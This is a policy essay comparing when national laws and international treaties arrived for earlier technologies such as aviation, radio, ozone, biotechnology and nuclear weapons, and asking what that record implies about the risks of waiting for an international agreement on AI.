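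*Making Global Markets* (Farrell and Newman, 2010) puts this into a more general theory with two parts. *Relative sequencing* means that a country's bargaining strength depends on whether it built its institutions before or after its rivals. *Policy feedback* means that existing rules change what officials and companies want from later negotiations.

Data protection fits relative sequencing, since European countries already had laws and supervisors when the Council of Europe wrote Convention 108. Recombinant DNA also fits, because NIH had a detailed code ready to send abroad in 1976. American aviation illustrates feedback, since the Department of Commerce's regulations became a reason to put off accepting the Paris Convention. An early national law can therefore strengthen a country's position in treaty talks but also delay its acceptance of the treaty.

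The case of modified organisms is harder for this theory to explain. Both the United States and the EU had capable regulators by the 1990s but still failed to agree. Drezner's point about the cost of changing existing rules explains this better.

International texts also influence national politics, according to Newman and Posner's *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*. The paper describes how, after an international network of regulators publishes a non-binding standard (*soft law*), politicians and officials who already wanted reform at home use it as a template. They need little expertise of their own, and they can present the standard as politically neutral. Opponents often have no worked-out alternative, so the reformers gain ground.

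One example is Basel II, a June 2004 agreement on how much capital banks should hold. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the large international banks supported it, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, resisted looser requirements for the biggest banks. Newman and Posner argue that the agreement made the rules its supporters favoured look more legitimate and weakened the FDIC's bargaining position.

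Newman and Posner's main evidence comes from the EU's financial reforms of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They say that theories like Drezner's would have predicted rival American and European rules in this case. But Drezner argued that the US and the EU agreed because both wanted tougher financial standards after the crises of the 1990s. So the dispute is about where European preferences came from. Newman and Posner's explanation is more detailed, because they also try to account for differences between parts of the financial sector.

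Their sequence fits many of the typical countries. The Philippines borrowed offences from the Budapest Convention, and Kenya wrote its biosafety law after joining the Cartagena Protocol, although both are treaties, not soft law. The template need not come from governments. *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) includes the scientists' meeting at Asilomar among its examples of global governance. But a template is useless unless people in the country want to use it, as Spain's long delay after ratifying Convention 108 suggests.

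### Treaties that ask for little

Positive lags would also be common if governments mostly agreed to treaties that required what they were already doing. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that most treaties ask for only modest changes. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually obey treaties without any threat of punishment and had concluded that enforcement was not very important.

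They compare this to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. If a board cuts rehearsals and the orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, the board may decide that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and tend to avoid ones they expect members to break.

To make the comparison fair, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They then show why deep treaties need stronger enforcement, using a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains even more for a while if it cheats. If a country cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for *n* periods. The treaty holds if

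gain from cheating once ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × benefit of the treaty per period

Here δ is the value a country puts on a benefit one period from now, relative to the same benefit today. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent then needs a punishment of only two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because they raise the gain from cheating faster than they raise the benefit of the treaty. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the sum in brackets is only 19, and the deepest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37 per cent.

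The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the link between depth and enforcement is plausible. Downs and colleagues also find this link in real agreements. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also gave the World Trade Organization stronger powers to authorise retaliation.

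The United States joined the Budapest Convention with few changes to its own law, which fits the argument. The EU's ratification of the AI convention also fits, since the EU said it would apply the treaty to companies through a law it already had. The Biological Weapons Convention fits too, but with a worse result. The United States had already renounced the weapons, while the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. No inspectors had the power to check whether countries complied.

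The argument works less well for countries that did not write the treaty. Spain and Kenya had to create new regulatory systems, and Britain had failed to pass a data protection law before it signed Convention 108. A treaty can therefore require little change from the pioneers but fairly large changes from other countries. This would help explain why the lags in the table are often positive for the first country and negative for the typical one.

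Britain and Australia are doubtful cases in aviation. Their 1920 Acts carried out the Paris Convention, but airlines were starting up, and both governments would probably have regulated them within a few years anyway. By the measure Downs and colleagues use, the treaty may have required little change even though the laws came after it.

### Using agreements abroad to win at home

Governments sometimes negotiate abroad because they are losing an argument at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with other governments at one table and with domestic legislators, parties and interest groups at the other, and a deal has to be acceptable at both.

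His main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output. President Carter promised to lift government controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Each was apparently giving way to foreign pressure.

Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted the policy but could not win without outside help. Schmidt posed as reluctant while privately favouring the stimulus, which his finance ministry and the central bank opposed. American negotiators invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil imports. According to Putnam, the three governments would probably not have made these changes without the summit, but foreign pressure alone would not have been enough.

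Digital copyright is the closest match, because Bruce Lehman openly treated the treaties as a second chance for the Clinton administration's stalled bills. British data protection is a weaker match. Convention 108 gave supporters of a law a commercial argument they lacked in the 1970s.

In both countries the treaty came before the national law. Putnam's theory predicts this order when leaders need a treaty to get a policy adopted at home. It explains little about recombinant DNA or cybercrime, where governments adopted national rules without needing an international agreement to justify them.

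The Paris Convention on aviation shows the limits of the tactic, because its link to the League of Nations hurt its chances in the Senate, even though the quarrel over the League had little to do with aviation. Putnam uses the Treaty of Versailles, which founded the League, as an example of a negotiator blocking a deal that others would accept. He reports evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the public and the Senate favoured the treaty with certain reservations, which the other main signatories could have accepted but President Wilson would not.

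### Wars and peace conferences

Three of the early agreements in the table each came at the end of a world war: the Paris Convention, the Chicago Convention and the decision to create the UN Atomic Energy Commission. At those times, large meetings brought the relevant officials together, and people expected new institutions.

The war clearly helped states reach an agreement on aviation in 1919, by settling the argument over sovereignty in the air. But the 1910 conference had already drafted most of the principles, so a text was almost ready when the opportunity came.

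In 1946 governments had an equally good opportunity, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to use it. A peace conference can speed up a treaty that the main powers are willing to accept, but it cannot resolve a serious disagreement between them.

The other treaties in the table had no such opening. Governments negotiated the agreements on biological weapons, data protection, copyright, cybercrime and modified organisms in peacetime. Wars therefore help explain only a few dates, mostly from before 1950. Chance events also affect the timing of national laws, such as the airship crash that preceded the Air Commerce Act.

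### A check on radio

The cases so far suggest that a country leading in a technology usually legislates first if its law can work without other countries' cooperation. It is more likely to negotiate first if the rule would achieve little alone, or if its government needs a treaty to overcome opposition at home. Countries that are neither pioneers nor leaders tend to use whatever text is available. Radio and ozone are useful tests of this pattern because it was not based on them.

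In the early 1900s, people used radio mainly to send messages between ships and the shore. The leading company, Marconi's of Britain, had stations that often refused to deal with ships using rival equipment. On 3 November 1906, governments signed a convention in Berlin that required ships and coastal stations to exchange messages whatever equipment they had, and it took effect on 1 July 1908.

The United States signed the convention, but the Senate did not consent until April 1912. Congress then passed the Radio Act on 13 August 1912, which required stations and operators to have licences and applied much of the convention. The act came 5.8 years after the convention was signed and 4.1 years after it entered into force. Congress had passed a narrower law in June 1910 that made large passenger ships carry radio, 3.6 years after signing and 2 years after entry into force.

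Britain passed its Wireless Telegraphy Act in August 1904, 2.2 years before the Berlin signing. This positive lag fits the pattern because Britain, as the home of the leading company, was the technology leader. A government can license the stations on its own territory without help, but making a foreign station answer a ship in distress required a treaty.

Radio is evidence against the idea that powerful states export their rules. Germany had called the conference, and the main result was a duty that weakened the leading British company. No world war provided an opening. The case also gives little support to Putnam's theory, because the American navy wanted the convention but the Senate took more than five years to consent. The Titanic sank less than two weeks after the Senate's consent, so the disaster cannot explain that vote, though it probably helped the Radio Act through Congress.

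### A check on ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 scientists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1978 the United States banned them as propellants in most aerosol sprays. That was 9.5 years before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, on 16 September 1987, and 10.8 years before it entered into force, on 1 January 1989.

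This order doesn't fit well with the idea that governments act alone only when it protects their own people. A CFC molecule released in Ohio does as much damage to the ozone layer as one released in France, so Americans paid the full cost of the ban but received only part of the benefit. The United States probably acted alone because the ban was cheap. Manufacturers already had other propellants for most sprays, and many consumers had turned against CFCs. The United States imposed a similar ban on CFCs in refrigerators and industrial solvents, where substitutes were much harder to find, only after it had a treaty.

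A country's losses from acting alone therefore matter as well as its gains. This also helps explain the case of recombinant DNA, where the NIH Guidelines slowed research but did not threaten a large industry.

Ozone supports Drezner's argument better than radio does. In the early 1980s the United States and several allies proposed extending their own limits on aerosols worldwide. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it had adopted in 1980 and which its producers could meet easily. Neither side would adopt the other's rule, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts. After scientists had reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, governments agreed in Montreal to freeze CFCs and then cut them by half, a formula that was neither side's existing law.

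Downs and colleagues use the Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow treaty, because most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it. They cite the economists Murdoch and Sandler, who thought it might be more symbolic than a real case of cooperation. This is a reasonable reading of the first version, but in 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely, which went well beyond the aerosol bans. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the deeper commitment had some enforcement behind it, as Downs and colleagues' theory would predict.

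Most developing countries had no controls on CFCs before Montreal. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay for the change. For these countries the treaty came before national rules, as the Cartagena Protocol did for Kenya, and in both cases foreign money helped them carry out the treaty.

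## What the historical order can show about AI risk

The history of earlier technologies invites a reassuring argument about AI:

1. International control of a new technology usually arrives years or decades after national rules.
2. National rules keep the danger manageable in the meantime.
3. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So the lack of an AI treaty in force is no cause for alarm.

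Nye's work on cyberspace supports the weaker conclusion that the lack of a treaty in the early years is poor evidence that diplomacy is failing. This conclusion depends on only the first of the three premises needed for a conclusion about danger.

### Two ways to count the same cases

The *rule of succession*, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, turns a short record into a probability. If something happened in *s* out of *n* independent cases, and we know nothing else about how often it happens, the chance that it will happen in the next case is

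(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The extra numbers act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a perfect record in a few cases never gives certainty.

Eight of the earlier treaties in the table of lags are in force, and at least one country had a binding rule before each of them. By Laplace's rule of succession, eight out of eight gives a 90 per cent chance that some national rule will come before the next treaty.

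A second coding counts each subject once, looks only at the technology leader, and dates the first international step by its signing or adoption. National rules came first for aviation, laboratory work on recombinant DNA, modified organisms and cybercrime. The international step came first for atomic energy, biological weapons, digital copyright and data protection, on which the United States still has no general law. The coding excludes internet names because they lack a clear national rule. National rules therefore came first in four of eight cases, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (4+1)/(8+2), or 50 per cent, that they will come first in the next case.

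The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but these are not. The Chicago Convention grew out of the Paris Convention, the Council of Europe produced the treaties on both data protection and cybercrime, and the United States is the leader in almost every row. If the eight treaties carry only as much information as four independent ones, the first estimate falls from 90 to 83 per cent. The choice of coding therefore matters more than the shortage of cases. Both figures concern only the order in which governments act, so neither is the probability that waiting is safe.

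### The technologies people survived

Most of these technologies could not have caused a global catastrophe. The late treaty on aviation led to quarrels over balloons and air routes, and the late treaty on cybercrime let some hackers escape. Only nuclear and biological weapons could plausibly have killed people on a global scale, and in both cases the first international step came before the American statute. From those two cases alone, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/4 that national rules come first. Two cases are far too few to rely on, but they are the closest to the worst fears about AI, and both go against the first premise.

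The record also has a selection effect, because only survivors can write history. If a hundred worlds each waited 24 years for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the wait carried a 30 per cent risk of a war that killed everyone, about seventy would survive. Historians in those worlds would record that the treaty came late and that people lived through the delay. They would record the same thing if the risk had been 1 per cent, so survival doesn't show that the risk was low.

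This problem applies only to disasters that would have left no one alive to record them. If a modified bacterium had escaped from a laboratory in 1980 and caused an epidemic, people would have known, so the absence of such an epidemic is evidence about that risk.

### What happened during the wait

National rules have a mixed record of managing danger while governments negotiate. The laboratory rules on recombinant DNA worked well, partly because the danger proved smaller than biologists had feared.

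The atomic case is less comforting. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) notes that some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, despite the secrecy rules in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. President Kennedy later warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Vermeer counts this limited spread as a success, but much of the credit belongs to international measures such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reassuring argument is that such measures can wait.

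Cyberattacks are another poor fit. Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, an essay by a former South Korean delegate to the UN's cyber talks, points out that the talks began in 1998 and took until 2015 to establish that international law applies in cyberspace. In those years, attackers damaged power grids and nuclear facilities and interfered with elections, mostly without punishment. Many of the countries involved already had laws against hacking.

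The second premise is even weaker for AI, because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no federal frontier AI law. Even with such a law, national rules would fall short, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). A trained model is a digital file, so people can copy or steal it and use it in another country.

### Decades of delay beside three years of progress

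In biotechnology, the international steps on laboratory safety, field use and trade came 10 to 27 years after the NIH Guidelines. AI has changed a great deal in much less time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is about eight doublings in three years, slightly more time than the Paris Convention took to go from signature to entry into force.

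METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the later figure is only a rough lower bound. A model that can handle a task 200 times longer is not 200 times more dangerous, and progress could slow. Still, a ten-year delay would be harmless only if AI changed slowly or national rules kept up with it. The lags seen with slower technologies are not evidence that either will happen.

### Whether historical comparisons mislead

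Some critics in the literature that Hatz reviews reject the comparison with earlier technologies altogether. They object that nuclear weapons are one kind of military hardware, while AI is software with uses across the economy. Private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its risks.

Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful even when two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, as well as warnings from failed plans and examples of bold proposals that leaders once took seriously. Finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive.

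Her defence justifies using past cases as a source of ideas, but it does little to support the reassuring argument. That argument relies on a base rate, which is useful only if AI is similar enough to the earlier cases, so each difference the critics list weakens it. Hatz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can test directly whether an earlier treaty would have changed what happened after 1946.

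Vermeer thinks the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If it is very dangerous, expensive and tied to physical equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance may be a suitable model. If it is low-risk, the internet may be a better one, and if it is accessible but dangerous, genetic engineering may be. The order of national and international rules differed in each of these cases, so choosing an analogy also means partly choosing an answer about which rules come first.

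Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can see AI development. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, the physicist Steven Koonin says they mostly cannot. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and measure uranium, but a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He thinks a determined group needs only a credit card and a cloud account.

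Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes nearly the opposite view. He estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in chipmaking each depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

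Koonin and Belfield are partly talking about different models. Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers, far below the frontier, while Belfield is writing about the few largest projects. Both could be right, in which case inspection would work for a new capability only while that capability was expensive.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years and $10,000 in ten. An inspection agency created ten years from now could still monitor the newest models, but by then many people could afford to train a model as capable as today's.

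### National rules as the first stage of a plan

Belfield also starts with national rules, but he means them as the foundation for three further institutions. Companies would first have to tell their government about large training runs. Later they might also need approval to start a run, audits of their data centres and permission to release a model. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would then align and check the national systems. A treaty would bar countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could develop frontier AI in a joint project.

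Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and is encouraged by the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But his first stage has proved fragile. In September 2024 he counted American executive action among the foundations, and four months later Trump revoked Biden's order. The network of AI institutes, which he hoped would grow into the agency, became a forum for measurement. He also concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers no longer needed ever more computing power.

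Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization modelled on aviation. ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that supervision falls short. The new organisation would likewise certify countries, while national regulators licensed and inspected the companies. Governments would therefore not have to let foreign inspectors near their companies' secrets. The organisation could also do the monitoring for countries that lack the staff.

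Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. If Japan joined and a neighbouring country did not, for example, Japan would turn away any medical scanner from that country whose software contained an uncertified model. Each member would normally be tempted to leave enforcement to the others, but a member that failed to write the ban into its own law could lose its certificate.

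The weak point is the border check, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, whereas an airline has to land its aircraft where officials can see it. Trager and colleagues admit that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators who cannot rely on one another's standards. Excluding non-members can also deter countries from joining, as the Paris Convention's ban on non-members' aircraft did, although the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol on ozone seem to have worked better.

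A national law can also apply beyond the country's borders without a new international organisation. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, argue that the law Britain had promised should have an international scope, because developers are scattered around the world and their models can easily cross borders. Such a law would blur the line between national and international rules, but a country can impose its rules on foreign developers only if they care about its market.

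### Early bodies and small agreements

Ho and colleagues see a case for building some international bodies early, because several dangers may require action before anyone has seen them happen. They describe four possible bodies:

- a scientific commission to build agreement on AI's risks and opportunities;
- an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps check compliance;
- a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI;
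- a joint project for safety research.

The UN's scientific panel of 2025 closely resembles the first institution that Ho and colleagues proposed, a commission modelled on the UN's climate panel. It even has the brief they suggested, to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They also foresaw its main difficulty, which is building a scientific consensus on the dangers of advanced AI. Research on the subject was thin compared with the 14,000 papers behind the climate panel's assessment, and they doubted that a body with broad political representation could build one.

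There is also reason to be cautious about an international standards organisation, because international standard-setting is slow. A small group of leading countries could move faster on urgent risks, but might find it harder to bring in others later. The UN Atomic Energy Commission shows another limit of acting early. The General Assembly created it within six months of Hiroshima, but it still failed when the main powers disagreed.

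Stanford FSI's essay recommends that governments update each industry's rules for AI rather than pursue grand frameworks. Its author saw delegates at the UN cyber talks put more effort into opposing rivals' proposals than into finding common ground. Meanwhile, a UN forum on vehicle standards began discussing car cybersecurity in 2018 and approved a binding regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, and by 2024 it also covered scooters and motorcycles.

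This is a good answer for AI in cars or medical devices. It helps much less with a general-purpose model that could assist someone in making a weapon, because no existing industry regulator is responsible for the model itself. The car regulation was also quick because the forum had decades of experience and manufacturers already needed approval for their vehicles.

Koonin also wants narrow agreements, but on the worst uses of AI: AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and lethal weapons without meaningful human control. His template is the screening of DNA orders, in which companies check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen. He acknowledges that AI could design new sequences that the screening databases miss, so even screening may not keep working.

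### Coordinating the pace, and the fear of losing the lead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the broadcaster ETV Bharat. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose Hoover paper Koonin discusses, calls for a US–China détente built on AI arms control.

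Koonin objects that a country that restrains its own developers may hand the lead to a rival, and he calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He argues that the temptation to break an agreement would grow as the technology improved, because AI brings military and intelligence advantages as well as economic ones. An authoritarian state could cheat in secret, while an open society's compliance would be visible. A company unwilling to accept domestic supervision could also move abroad or publish its model.

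The objection is much stronger against national rules that stop a company from training or releasing a model than against rules that require disclosure. Koonin himself would require American developers to document their models' capabilities and safety tests and open the records to a government body. California's law on frontier AI mostly requires similar disclosures, which developers can make without slowing down much.

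Strict rules sometimes give a country influence abroad, as they did when the American FDA became the world's reference point for medicines. Trager and colleagues add that companies under strict rules often lobby other countries to adopt them. But influence over foreign regulations would not compensate a government that feared falling behind militarily.

Coordinating the pace is meant to avoid this loss by having rivals slow down together. It works only if each side can check the other, which depends on the disputed question of whether data centres and chips are visible enough to inspect. Amodei's first step does not require rivals to check each other, since a company can admit evaluators whatever its competitors do, but it does not by itself slow anyone down.

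If Koonin is right about the costs, the reassuring argument is even weaker. The American bans on CFCs suggest that a government may act alone when a rule is cheap but wait for a treaty when it is expensive. Limits on the most capable models would be expensive for the leading country, which would probably put off the strictest rules until its rivals accepted them too. In the meantime there would be neither a treaty nor the national rules that are supposed to manage the danger until one exists.
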